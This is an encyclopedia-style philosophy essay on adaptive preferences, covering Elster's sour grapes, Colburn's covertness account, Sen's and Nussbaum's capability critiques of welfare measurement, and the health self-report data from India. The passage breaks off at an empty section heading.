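# Adaptive preferences and the authenticity of preferences shaped by circumstance

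## What is an adaptive preference?

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because of which options are, or seem, open to her. The standard example is Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes. A hungry fox jumps for grapes hanging high on a vine, cannot reach them, and walks off saying that they are sour anyway. In La Fontaine's seventeenth-century French version, the grapes look ripe and red, so the reader can tell that the fox has no grounds for calling them sour. La Fontaine ends by asking whether the fox did not do better than to complain.

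A twelve-year-old girl lives in a village without a school. The nearest one is a day's walk away, and no girl she knows has ever attended it. When a visitor asks whether she would like to go, she says she never wanted to. She may be sincere. She has plenty to do, likes looking after the goats, and does not feel deprived. But she might well have wanted to go if the school were nearby, so the visitor has to decide how much weight to give her answer.

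The social theorist Jon Elster named the phenomenon in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He was criticizing the form of utilitarianism that makes the satisfaction of people's wants the criterion of justice and social choice. By that criterion, keeping the grapes from the fox in the fable does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. Yet he thinks so only because he is convinced that he will not get them, so the allocation produced the preference that is supposed to justify it.

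### Preferences, options and welfare

To have a preference is to rank one thing above another, such as tea above coffee or herding goats above going to school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences reports that economists and psychologists now mostly treat such a ranking as a state of mind that puts the options in order without specifying how much more one is preferred than another. The girl's preference is therefore a comparison between herding and school, and it can change because she comes to think less of school or more of herding.

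Her feasible options are the things she could actually do, which in practice include herding but not school. Her beliefs about her options matter at least as much as the facts, because adaptation is a psychological process. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, locates the cause in a person's beliefs about what is unavailable. If the girl could have a free place at a boarding school but nobody had told her about it, school would be feasible, but the offer would do nothing to sustain her wish to go.

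Much of economic theory does not allow for this kind of dependence. Social choice theory, for instance, studies how to combine individual rankings of alternatives into a collective one. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, points out that social choice theorists take these rankings as given and assume that the set of alternatives has no causal influence on them; this assumption is false for adaptive preferences.

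The assumption matters most to anyone who holds the preference-satisfaction view of welfare, on which a person's life goes better to the extent that she gets what she prefers. The view has an obvious appeal. If a man prefers a small flat near his friends to a large house in the suburbs, he is better off in the flat, whatever his parents think, and we don't need a theory of the good life to say so. But the view also implies that the girl is doing well. She prefers the goats and has them, so she loses nothing if the government builds its next school somewhere else.

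Autonomy means governing one's life by motives and reasons that are one's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), philosophers usually hold that it requires both competence, which includes rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, the property of a preference that makes it the person's own. Someone hypnotized into craving raw onions may reason faultlessly about where to buy them, so she is competent, but the craving is hardly hers. A person can also lack autonomy in just one part of her life. The encyclopedia's example is an addicted smoker who governs most of her life well but cannot control her smoking.

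### Cases easily mistaken for adaptation

A person might say "I never wanted to go to school" for many reasons, several of which don't involve adaptation.

The girl may have learned that the school is bad. Suppose she spent a week with a cousin who attends it, saw ninety children in one room, a teacher who came two days in five and frequent beatings, and no longer wanted to go. Her preference changed while school was out of reach, but this isn't adaptation, because it changed in response to what the school is like rather than because school was unavailable. If a road opened tomorrow, she would still stay at home, and with good reason.

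The fox's remark is confusing here because he talks as if he had learned something. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), argues that he is irrational because he forms a belief about the grapes for reasons that have no bearing on whether it is true. Richard Holton adds in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* that this makes the fable a slightly inaccurate illustration. The fox could have stopped wanting the grapes without making any mistake about them. A girl who has persuaded herself that school teaches nothing useful and a girl who has merely stopped thinking about school have both adapted, but only the first holds a belief that evidence could refute. The term "sour grapes" usually covers any case in which someone values an option less because it is out of reach, but Breakey reserves it for cases with the false belief.

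Or she may have given up the plan but still wish to go. She stopped asking her father after he refused twice, but if he changed his mind tonight she would leave in the morning. Breakey insists that this is not adaptation, because the preference itself has to change. Choosing something else because the first choice would require too great a sacrifice does not change the preference. He also describes a bleaker variant, which psychologists call learned helplessness. After enough failures, a person concludes that nothing she does will improve her situation. She still has the same wants and is unhappy, but she stops acting on them. All these girls spend their days in the same way, so an observer who infers preferences from conduct alone will conclude that each is content to herd goats.

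Theorists disagree about whether forced trade-offs are adaptive preferences. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, a master's thesis, discusses a mother who marries a financially stable man because she cannot otherwise feed her daughter. The philosopher Serene Khader's taxonomy includes such trade-offs among adaptive preferences. The thesis argues for excluding them and for treating adaptive preferences as psychological traits. The thesis has the stronger argument, because poverty removed the options the mother ranked higher, and nothing in her story suggests that her ranking of possible lives changed.

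Habit is harder to distinguish from adaptation. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster distinguishes preferences that adjust to what is possible, to what other people do and to what one has done in the past, and he thinks that all of them detract from autonomy. A second girl, who was always free to attend a school across the road, might be just as attached to her goats after six years with them, but out of habit and not for lack of options. For the girl in the village without a school, both causes are present, because she got the goats for want of anything else to do and then grew used to them over six years. Whether her preference counts as adaptive depends on how far back one traces its causes.

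The girl may also be saying what is safe, since her father is in the room and the visitor may be from the government. Elster observes that stating a preference is an action, and a person can have good reasons to misstate one. His example is voting, where people can gain under some counting methods by reporting a false ranking. If the girl is misstating her preference, she would give a trusted aunt a different answer in private, but if her preference has adapted, her answer would stay the same. She may, however, come to mean the safe answer if she gives it for long enough. In discussing political debate, Elster recalls Pascal's thought that people end up with the preferences they began by faking.

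Lastly, another person may have planted the preference. Suppose an uncle who needs his niece's labour tells her that schooling makes girls ill, and she believes him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides self-rule into two components, the capacity to rule oneself and independence from this kind of manipulation. Adaptation doesn't require a manipulator. Nobody hung the grapes high to change the fox's tastes; in Holton's preface, only a blind causal mechanism brings his desires into line with the world. But a manipulator can use that mechanism by changing someone's options. The uncle might persuade the district to build its school elsewhere, expecting his niece to lose interest once she can no longer hope to attend.

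### A broad and a narrow sense

Writers use "adaptive preference" in two senses. In the broad sense, it covers any preference that someone has because of the options open to her. Nearly everybody has many of these. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) concedes that in one sense all preferences are adaptive, since people form them by considering their abilities and what they can reasonably expect. A child who plans to become the best basketball player in the world usually grows into an adult with other plans, and few would call the adult's plans defective. Even the broad sense has a limit, though. Elster uses a separate term, "counter-adaptive", for preferences that shift away from what is available, as when forbidden fruit tastes sweeter, although these also depend on the options.

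In the narrow sense, an adaptive preference is one that circumstance has shaped and that is defective in some way. Writers disagree about the defect. Colburn's definition requires that the person's preferences change in light of her options without her knowing it. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* starts from a political definition common in development work, on which the preference arises under oppression and seems to perpetuate it. Schulz (2014) applies "adaptive preferences" to good and bad cases alike, but notes that some philosophers reserve the term for the bad ones and call the good ones "character planning", Elster's name for deliberately changing one's own wants, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might.

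Much of the argument depends on which sense a writer has in mind. People who have never had an illness tend to judge it to be worse than patients who live with it do, and a health service dividing its budget has to decide whose judgement to use. One way of dismissing the patients' judgement is to say that their preferences are adaptive. Mitchell (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences, Adapted Preferences*, replies that the patients have adapted in the ordinary way that people get used to their circumstances, and that none of the main accounts of adaptive preference shows their preferences to be irrational. Put in terms of the two senses, her point is that the patients' preferences are adaptive in the broad sense, which is no reason to discount them. Being adaptive in the narrow sense would be a reason, but someone has to show that they are.

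A similar confusion occurs in disputes over the capability approach, which assesses how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do or be something of value, such as being healthy or educated. Critics complain that its advocates insult poor women and disabled people by calling their preferences adaptive, which the critics take to imply that these people can't think rationally. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* argues that this complaint confuses two charges. One is that a preference is irrational and a poor guide to the person's own interests. The other is that it is a rational response to her situation but a poor guide to what justice entitles her to. The girl's contentment could easily be the second kind. If she is never going to leave the village, it is sensible for her to accept her life with the goats, but that doesn't justify the district in refusing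 her a school.

Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018). He takes no position on whether the usual examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, adaptation cannot be the reason. On this view, the fault must lie in something that accompanies adaptation in the bad cases, perhaps ignorance or mistreatment, and theorists would do better to study that directly. Dorsey's challenge is easier to assess with the broad sense of "adaptive preference", because the narrow sense makes such preferences defective by definition, when that ought to be argued.

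### Whose preference, and whose benefit?

Two questions about any adaptive preference remain once the terms are clear. Is the preference the person's own? And does satisfying it benefit her?

Whether a preference is someone's own is a separate question from whether satisfying it is good for them. Breakey imagines a woman, Amy, whose parents saw money in her talent for tennis and forced her to practice relentlessly as a child. She is now free of them and loves the game. Her preference has a thoroughly bad origin, and on some theories of autonomy it is not fully hers, yet stopping her from playing would do her real harm. Conversely, someone who has lost nearly everything may deliberately train herself over years to want very little. Few would deny that her modest wants are her own, but even if she gets what she now wants, she may still be worse off than she would have been with more to want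 and more to have. Holton's preface raises the same doubt about the fox, who would have done better with the grapes however well he managed without them.

On the unamended preference-satisfaction view, satisfying a preference adds to a person's welfare wherever the preference came from. Many defenders of the view find this hard to accept and exclude preferences that people formed in non-autonomous ways. Judging the girl's welfare then requires first judging whether her preference is authentic, which in turn requires a test for authenticity that others could apply to her.

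Both questions matter for judging the influence of AI systems. One proposed standard compares a person's preferences with those she would have had if the system had not acted on her. This standard assumes that the changes her preferences would have gone through anyway are acceptable, and the case of the girl in the village is a reason to doubt that.

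## What goes wrong when a want shrinks to fit the options?

For Elster, an adaptive preference is faulty because of how the person came to have it. There is nothing wrong with disliking grapes, and many people prefer goats to lessons for good reasons. He first argued this in the essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), and then in a chapter of the 1983 book. Later writers have mostly accepted his examples but disputed his explanation of them.

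An example makes their disagreements easier to follow. Ana trained from the age of eight for a place in an orchestra. Over five years she auditioned for eleven orchestras, and all of them turned her down. She took a job teaching the violin at a primary school to pay the rent. Three years later, she says she would rather teach than play in any orchestra.

### Elster's question to utilitarians

Elster objects to every variety of utilitarianism by asking why we should count a want that a lack of options produced, as with the fox and the grapes. The ordinal variety uses only the order in which people rank outcomes. If a man prefers the countryside while he lives there and the city while he lives in the city, his rankings give no guidance about where he should live, because living in each place makes him prefer it. The cardinal variety can add up his satisfaction in each place and compare the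 totals, but it treats the contentment of someone who has given up like any other contentment. Elster objects that we don't want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, or to have people tranquillise themselves by adapting.

He also does not think that a theory escapes the problem by measuring something other than satisfaction. John Rawls's theory of justice, for example, compares people's shares of primary goods, such as income and liberties. But it still needs preferences to compare two bundles when neither contains more of everything, and those preferences may be adaptive.

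### A process behind the person's back

Wanting many things that one cannot have is hard to live with. One escape is the blind mechanism that changed the fox's mind. Elster likens it to a drive that works without the person's awareness. His example is the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for easing uncomfortable conflicts among one's attitudes. Later researchers have studied this process in the laboratory.

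The alternative is character planning, in which a person notices her frustration, understands its cause and acts on a second-order preference (a preference about which preferences to have). The chapter in *Sour grapes* opens with a remark by S.-C. Kolm, who wrote on the economics of Buddhism. Kolm says the fox's words would be good Buddhism if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

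Elster distinguishes three ways a man might react to missing a promotion. If the man decides that his superiors fear his ability, he is thinking wishfully, because he misperceives his situation. If he decides that the top job isn't worth having, his preference has adapted. If he rearranges his life to enjoy the leisure that the lesser job allows, he is planning his character.

Adaptation usually lowers a person's opinion of what she can't have, while character planning raises her opinion of what she can have. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, leaving people meeker than their circumstances require. Ana would overshoot if, after failing to join an orchestra, she lost interest in both orchestras and the string quartet that was happy to have her. A planner can stop adjusting her wants at the right point, which Elster places slightly beyond her means because he thinks happiness requires having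 something left to want.

In the book's *Preface and acknowledgements*, he says he had earlier been too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own character, and calls it hubris to think one can master one's soul.

Learning also differs from adaptation in that returning to the old circumstances does not by itself reverse it. A farm labourer moves to the city reluctantly and comes to prefer it. Moving him back to the farm will restore his old preference if he has only grown used to the city and resigned himself to it, but the move alone will not do so if he has learned what city life is like. Elster wants social choice to give more weight to people who know both ways of life, but he sees a limit to this, because people who spent every second year of childhood in the countryside would choose between town and country with more information but have less character.

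In precommitment, a preference leads people to restrict their own options, which is the reverse of adaptation. Some couples, for example, marry to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Years later, however, they may be content only because leaving has become difficult, in which case the restriction produces the preference. Elster notes that other couples refuse to marry because they want to be sure that their love is not an adaptation.

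In his account of manipulation, Elster follows the historian Paul Veyne in arguing that subjects become content with little because frustration would be intolerable to them. Their rulers benefit from this contentment, but in Elster's view the benefit does not explain it, so it does not show that the rulers arranged it or are to blame.

### What happens when the option returns

Since people can rarely observe a want being formed, Elster looks for signs that outsiders could use. The simplest sign of adaptation is that the old want returns when the option does. If an orchestra offered Ana a seat and her old ambition returned at once, this would suggest that she had adapted rather than learned anything about orchestras or teaching. Elster admits that the sign is imperfect, because addictions can also outlast the circumstances that produced them and some learning can be undone. Character planning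 may also be just as reversible as adaptation, since a Stoic who trained herself out of a hopeless wish has good reason to let it return once there is hope.

When someone whose preferences have adapted gets a new option, she may adapt again, so that she once more prefers whatever she has. Or she may stop adapting altogether, which we would know if she now wanted something still out of reach. If Ana joined the orchestra and began to long for a solo career, Elster would take this as evidence that she had stopped adapting.

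He also proposes a test of freedom to do otherwise. If a person wants to do something and knows she is free either to do it or not to, then necessity cannot be shaping her want. This seems too strong, since a want formed when she had no alternative may persist out of habit after alternatives arrive. Having many unsatisfied wants is weaker evidence that necessity isn't shaping a person's wants, because she evidently doesn't shrink all of them to fit her options.

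Elster's most precise proposal, which he offers tentatively, is a condition on rankings. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of feasible options, and let P₁ and P₂ stand for strict preference in the rankings that go with them. The preferences are autonomous only if there are no options x and y, feasible or not, such that

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

When a person's options change, Elster allows a preference to become indifference, or indifference to become a preference, but he doesn't allow a strict preference to reverse. For instance, when the fox gives up on the grapes, he shouldn't also swap his ranking of raspberries and strawberries. Elster also gives the example of a free civilian who ranks being a civilian first, being a prisoner in a concentration camp second and being a guard there last. Once inside the camp, he ranks being a guard first, being a civilian second and being a prisoner last. If he had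 instead become indifferent between being a civilian and being a prisoner, and still ranked being a guard below both, Elster would have credited him with a truly Stoic mastery of himself.

But learning also reverses preferences. The labourer who discovers that he likes the city has reversed a strict preference, and Elster himself thinks social choice should respect such changes. Elster's condition can therefore help distinguish adaptation from character planning only after we have ruled out learning.

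### Covert influence

These signs may help an observer detect adaptation, but they don't explain what is bad about it. Elster argues that adaptation is bad because it undermines autonomy, which he describes as "being for desires what judgment is for belief". Colburn objects that Elster never defines autonomy, and treats it as "a mere residual", whatever is left after removing the desires that certain irrational processes have produced. This is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can say which processes undermine it.

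Colburn also finds three ways in which Elster distinguishes adaptation from character planning, and rejects them all. Elster sometimes calls adaptation purely causal, but deliberate planning has causes too. He sometimes stresses that adaptation is unconscious, but people seldom cultivate hunger or sleepiness consciously, and nobody thinks eating and sleeping threaten autonomy. Elsewhere he contrasts drives with second-order preferences. Yet a wife in a chauvinistic society may adapt by coming to want to have only obedient desires, which is itself a second-order preference.

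In place of these contrasts, Colburn offers the following argument:

1. Autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision.
2. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge her aims valuable if she reflected on them, and her reflection must be free of influences that make the decision less her own.
3. An influence is covert if it can explain a preference only while the person is unaware of it.
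4. Covert influences make a decision less her own, because the reasons she would give for her preference play no part in the true explanation.
5. Adaptation is always covert.
6. Adaptation therefore undermines autonomy. Character planning does not do so in this way, because it is a conscious procedure.

His main illustration, which he borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. (The market researcher behind the story later admitted to faking the evidence.) A woman in the audience wants ice cream and thinks she wants it for its taste. If she is told about the advertisements, her desire may vanish, or it may persist as a craving that she disowns. It may also persist because she has other reasons to want ice cream, but then the advertisements no longer explain it. In each case, the advertisements do not explain any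 preference that she sincerely holds while knowing about them.

The fifth step is the weakest. Colburn defends it by arguing that the fox can't keep citing the sourness of the grapes once he realizes he thinks them sour only because he can't reach them. This works for the fox, who has a false belief, but less well for someone who has merely stopped wanting something. Ana can say, "I'd still want the orchestra if one of them had taken me," and still prefer to teach.

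Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, turns covertness into a definition of authenticity. He wants a theory of welfare that respects people's own perspectives without counting the satisfaction of every preference they happen to have. He therefore uses "authentic" for the preferences whose satisfaction contributes to a person's life going well, and proposes that these are the preferences without a covert explanation. An explanation is covert if it meets three conditions:

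- a set of true claims, together with general laws such as those of psychology, necessitates the preference;
- the person does not believe all of these claims;
- she could not believe them all while they remained the explanation.

She need not know the general laws, so ignorance of neuroscience makes nobody's preferences inauthentic.

Colburn describes a woman who responds to sexism at work by ceasing to want to run the company. She now sincerely prefers a lesser job, but he thinks we can still ask whether her life would go better if she wanted more. His definition of authenticity doesn't exclude preferences for their content, so even stupid or malicious preferences can be authentic. But it settles how authenticity bears on welfare. If a cinema-goer's desire for ice cream is inauthentic, satisfying it contributes nothing to her welfare, however much she enjoys the ice cream, unless she also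 has an authentic preference for enjoying herself.

### Bruckner's reply

In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) argues that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences that covert influences produce. He suspects that Colburn confuses causal reasons with justificatory ones when discussing the case of a woman who wants ice cream. A causal reason is what caused the preference, and a justificatory reason is what counts in its favour. Advertisements may have caused the woman's desire, but the ice cream may still be cold and sweet, which is a good reason to want it on a hot evening.

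Bruckner also separates what causes a preference to form from what causes it to persist. A man may start going to church because he unconsciously wants his neighbours' approval, and still go twenty years later because he believes what he hears there. Exposing the original cause would embarrass him, but it would not show that anything is wrong with his preference now.

Bruckner thinks Colburn is sympathetic to one possible repair, which is to say that covert influence is harmful only when the person would reject her preference on learning its cause. Whether the influence is harmful would then depend mostly on her rejection. This would bring Colburn close to the view Bruckner defended in 2009, that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. Bruckner now adds that the person should reflect on the process that formed the preference as well as on its content.

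His reply refutes the claim that covertness is a defect in itself, but covertness can still matter because it prevents people from checking for mistakes. If Ana doesn't know that eleven rejections affected her opinion of orchestras, she will not ask whether they distorted it.

### Rankings and reasons

In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) examines the preferences a person ends up with by distinguishing tokens from types. A token is a particular thing, such as a job in Paris, and a type is a kind of thing, such as a job in a lively city. In sour grapes, the person changes her ranking of the tokens without reasoning about the types. In a typical case of character planning, she also revises the reasons behind her ranking. Suppose a woman fails to get the job in Paris and decides she prefers her job in a quiet town. If she still judges every other place by its museums and restaurants,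 her new ranking does not fit her reasons.

Colburn sets this proposal aside because he agrees with the philosopher David Zimmerman that the focus on content is misplaced and leads Bovens to overlook important kinds of adaptation. The woman might, for instance, gradually come to find museums tedious without realizing that the rejection had contributed. Her preferences would then fit her reasons perfectly, but they would have changed through a process much like the fox's. Bovens's distinction is more promising as evidence than as a definition, since a friend can more easily ask the woman what she looks for in a city than discover what caused her to stop wanting Paris.

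### A defence of wanting less

Breakey defends much of the ordinary scaling back of desires that Elster finds suspect. He calls it "Hellenistic Adaptation", after the Stoics and Epicureans, who taught that happiness depends on not wanting what one is unlikely to get. A person adapts in this way when she loses a desire because she is failing to satisfy it and has no reason to expect better. She must be aware of the failure on some level, but she need not decide to change.

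Breakey mainly argues that futile desires make people unhappy. They lead to disappointment, and to anxiety about things beyond one's control. They also compete with desires the person could satisfy, and some are unpleasant simply to have, like an itch. He adds, following the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, that anyone who wants what only others can give puts herself in their power, so wanting less can make her more autonomous. Elster allows something similar for Stoics who deliberately train themselves, but Breakey thinks Elster distinguishes such training too sharply from other ways of adapting one's desires. A man who burns his old photographs and tells himself to get over a former lover is shaping his own desires, even if he has no philosophical programme.

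Breakey suggests that Elster is really describing a different process, in which people who can't have something may work up a dislike of it and form a habit of dwelling on its defects, while still wanting it. This would explain why the dislike tends to go further than necessary and disappears so quickly when the thing becomes available. If Breakey is right, these two features, which Elster treats as signs of an adapted preference, are signs that the preference never really changed.

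The defence depends on the person judging her chances correctly. Breakey grants that people can adapt in misguided ways, and cites Epictetus's description of young women who devote themselves to pleasing men because they see no other route to happiness. Someone who loses a desire also loses a motive for improving the odds, and Breakey's argument from happiness does not remove that danger. He does restrict the political use of such preferences. They give others a reason to respect what the person consents to for herself, but don't justify decisions about other people's resources and opportunities.

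### Verdicts on the violinist

Suppose Ana never decided to give up on orchestras. Her ambition faded during her first two years at the school, and she now says she loves hearing a child play in tune for the first time. She still plays quartets at weekends. Then an orchestra unexpectedly offers her a seat, and she turns it down.

Elster's criteria conflict in her case. She used to rank the orchestra above teaching and now ranks it below, which violates his condition on rankings. But she has kept her quartets, which suggests that she hasn't overshot, and she chose teaching when she was free to leave it. The most likely explanation is that she learned what teaching is like, in which case Elster would have no objection. If she had accepted the seat and forgotten the children within a week, he would have had good reason to say she had adapted.

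For Colburn, it would matter why she refused. If she readily admits that she would never have taught at the school had an orchestra hired her, nothing about her preference need be covert. But if she refused out of wounded pride, and would stop preferring to teach if she recognized this, her preference is inauthentic on Colburn's definition even though it survived the return of the option. Bruckner's distinction between causes and justifications still leaves room to defend her, since wounded pride does not make the children's progress any less worthwhile.

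On Bovens's distinction, her case depends on what she now thinks a musician should aim for. If she still believes that nothing compares with playing in a great orchestra, she has changed her ranking without changing her reasons, and her case resembles sour grapes. If she has thought it over and now values passing music on above performing it, her case looks more like character planning, although she didn't plan the change.

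Breakey would find little to criticize in any of this. After eleven rejections, it was sensible for the violin teacher to want something else, and she is happier for it. But she would be wrong to tell her pupils that orchestras are not worth the effort, and the city would be wrong to close its youth orchestra because she no longer minds doing without one.

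## Why does contentment under deprivation trouble the measurement of welfare?

The fox and the violinist both gave up something they had once wanted, but people who grow up deprived may never have wanted what they lack, and may say they are content when asked. The philosopher John Stuart Mill faced this problem in 1869, when opponents of women's equality argued that women accepted their position voluntarily and made no complaint.

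Mill, in *The Subjection of Women*, describes what people call women's nature as "an eminently artificial thing". Upbringing and dependence on men had stunted some of women's abilities and forced the growth of others, as if a gardener had kept half of a tree in a vapour bath and the other half in snow. Men then assumed the tree had grown that way by itself. Mill concludes that nobody can know the natures of the two sexes by seeing them only in their present relation to each other.

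Mill also gives reasons not to treat women's silence as consent. Many women were protesting, and thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote. Others had learned to repress the same wish as improper. A wife who complained of violence had to go back to the man she had accused. Mill adds that subject groups usually object to the abuse of a power long before they object to the power itself.

Only the women who had learned to repress their wishes are plausible cases of adaptation, since the frightened wife still wants what she always wanted. Mill also blames men more directly than Elster blames rulers, because he thinks men wanted willing obedience from women and used education to get it. Mill would remove the legal barriers and let women find out what they really want by trying, so his remedy doesn't depend on knowing this beforehand.

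### Sen's argument against utility measures

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen turned a similar worry into an objection to the way utilitarians measure welfare. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People with little hope of improving their lives often limit their desires to what seems feasible and learn to enjoy small mercies, because this saves them from disappointment.
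2. Utilitarian measures of welfare record how happy people are or how far they get what they desire.
3. A deprived person who has adjusted in this way can therefore score well on these measures while her circumstances stay the same.
4. Someone who is underfed or overworked is deprived whatever she feels about it.
5. These measures therefore understate her deprivation.

Suppose a ministry asks two women to rate their lives out of ten, and both answer seven. One eats well but dislikes her long journey to work. The other eats once a day and is grateful for it. If the ministry allocates aid by these scores, it will treat the two women as equally well off. If the commuter's score drops to six the following year, she will get priority over the hungry woman.

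A determined utilitarian will reject the fourth premise. If welfare is happiness, then a hungry woman who is happy is doing well, and Sen has assumed what he needed to prove. He replies by pointing to illness and undernourishment, which harm a person whatever she says about them. This is persuasive for conditions that shorten her life, but less so for others, such as a lack of schooling that she never misses. A utilitarian can also say that the hungry woman would be happier still with more food. But this helps only if she has not adapted completely, and it doesn't make her present happiness score a good measure of her need.

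Sen considers an objection from anthropologists that the idea of personal welfare may not apply in some traditional societies. If a visitor asks a rural Indian woman about her own welfare, she may find the question unintelligible, or answer by describing how her family is doing. Sen replies that such perceptions vary within these societies, and change when women take paid work or enter politics. He also distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, meaning her pursuit of her goals, including goals for other people. A mother who gives her dinner to her children may achieve her goal even though going hungry reduces her well-being.

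To show how much such attitudes can conceal, Sen uses population figures, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of her own life. When he wrote, India had about 93 women for every 100 men, compared with 102 in Africa. At the African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women for the same number of men. Sen attributes such shortfalls partly to neglect, since women tend to outlive men when both receive similar food and medical care.

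A woman's low estimate of her own interests can also make her deprivation worse. Sen describes husband and wife as bargaining over how to divide the gains from cooperating. In the mathematician John Nash's standard model of bargaining, the outcome depends on how well each person would do under each possible agreement and how well each would do if cooperation broke down. Sen adds that it also depends on how each person perceives their own interests. Other things being equal, if a wife attaches less value to her own well-being, any resulting change in the bargain will leave her worse off. She may then get less education or have less chance of paid work, which weakens her position in the next round of bargaining. On this account, her contentment helps to perpetuate the inequality as well as hiding it from surveys.

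### What the health surveys show

Sen's best-known illustration comes from Singur, a village in West Bengal. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) traces it to India's first public health survey, which the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did. Widows were often poorer and more dependent on relatives than widowers, so they probably weren't that much healthier.

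The widows may have come to expect so little of their bodies that poor health no longer bothered them. That would be adaptation, but the survey answers alone cannot distinguish it from several other explanations. Some of the women may not have recognized that they had a treatable illness. Some may have thought it unseemly to complain to an official. In household surveys, one member often answers for another, and a son may not know how his mother feels. The widows may also have been younger on average than the widowers, because husbands were usually older than their wives and young widowers could remarry more easily than young widows.

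In a 2002 *British Medical Journal* article, Sen compared the Indian states of Kerala and Bihar with the United States. Kerala had the highest literacy and life expectancy (about 74 years) of any Indian state, but its people also reported the most illness. Bihar had low life expectancy and poor medical and educational facilities, yet its people reported some of the least illness. Americans reported the same illnesses at even higher rates than people in Kerala. If the Indian government had relied on these reports to decide where doctors were needed, it would have sent them to Kerala rather than Bihar.

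Sen attributes the pattern mainly to differences in what people know. Those with more schooling and better clinics can recognize their illnesses, while people in Bihar may take a treatable condition to be a natural part of life. This supports his claim that self-reports can mislead, but it is weaker evidence that people adapt their desires. A man who wrongly thinks his cough is normal at his age may still want very much to be well.

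Access to doctors affects what people can know about their own health. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (2018) notes that India has about 20 per cent of the world's disease burden but only 6 per cent of its hospital beds and 8 per cent of its doctors. People who have never had their blood pressure measured are unlikely to report that it is high.

Some of the difference may also be real, because where people live longer, more of them are old, and old people are ill more often. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study of Kerala in which people over sixty had more than four times younger adults' odds of reporting an ailment. The dates in Sen's comparison also don't match, since he set life expectancy in the mid-1990s beside reports of illness from the mid-1970s in India and the mid-1980s in the United States.

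Differences between states also don't tell us how rich and poor people within a state will answer. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an analysis of Indian national surveys from 1995 to 2004 in which people with no formal education had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting some illness that more educated people had. One might expect the opposite if deprivation made people overlook their illnesses. Srinivasan and colleagues' own analysis of a 2014 survey also found more reported illness among people of lower social and economic status. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (2023), however, cites Indian surveys in which wealthier people report more illness than poorer people, although the poor die younger.

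The differences between states have nevertheless lasted. Srinivasan and colleagues find that Kerala stayed above the national average for reported illness and Bihar below it in surveys going back to the 1950s, even though the official definition of illness changed. Early surveys counted people as ill if they were confined to bed or couldn't carry on their normal activities, while later ones counted anyone who felt unwell. Both patterns could be genuine, since better schools and clinics may help everyone in Kerala to notice illness, while poorer people in each state may be ill more often than their neighbours. Self-reports would then be a poor guide to which state needs more doctors, but a better one to who needs them within a state.

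### Capabilities and Nussbaum's list

In his alternative, the capability approach, Sen distinguishes a person's capabilities from her functionings, the things she actually does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. If the district builds a school in the goat-herding girl's village and she stays with her goats, her functionings don't change, but she gains a capability. Under this approach, her situation has improved even if she reports being no happier.

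For poor countries, Sen recommends looking at measures such as length of life, nutrition, health and education, which are less affected by resignation than satisfaction is. He considers the capability to be happy important, but refuses to use happiness as the measure of all other capabilities. He also admits that combining different capabilities into one index is difficult. If a region's schools improve while its hospitals decline, its people must still decide how much each matters.

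The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the approach into a political theory with a list of central capabilities that every government should secure. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that any defence of universal norms must treat some of the things people want as more important than others. She also argues that some existing preferences are bad grounds for social policy. Her list includes things that many men have not wanted women to have, and things that many women have not wanted for themselves.

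Martha Nussbaum bases much of her argument on women she met in India. In Andhra Pradesh, she talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Afterwards, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. Another woman, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she thought nothing would change.

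Nussbaum also describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that women had to put up with it. Before she left her husband and began helping other battered women go to the police, she seems to have had no idea that the abuse violated her rights.

Unlike Elster, Nussbaum judges preferences partly by their content, not only by how they arose. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, explains that Nussbaum applies the term to people who don't want items on her list because of injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit. This includes people who never had the want, such as the women in Andhra Pradesh, who may never have thought of demanding clean water. Elster's account fits them less well, because his fox wanted the grapes before giving up on them.

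Sen and Nussbaum agree that satisfaction is a poor measure of how deprived people are doing, but Nussbaum draws a stronger conclusion. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen gives examples of valuable capabilities and uses adaptation as a reason to look beyond utility. Nussbaum uses a definite list of capabilities to justify basic political principles, even against the wishes of some of the people those principles are meant to help.

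Nussbaum recognizes that this may seem paternalistic. Her main answer is that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them, so a woman who has the right to vote can stay at home on election day. But she concedes that her idea of choice involves critical reasoning, and that many people don't live that way. Her answer therefore works better for a woman who has thought about voting and decided against it than for one who has never considered it.

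### Baber's reply

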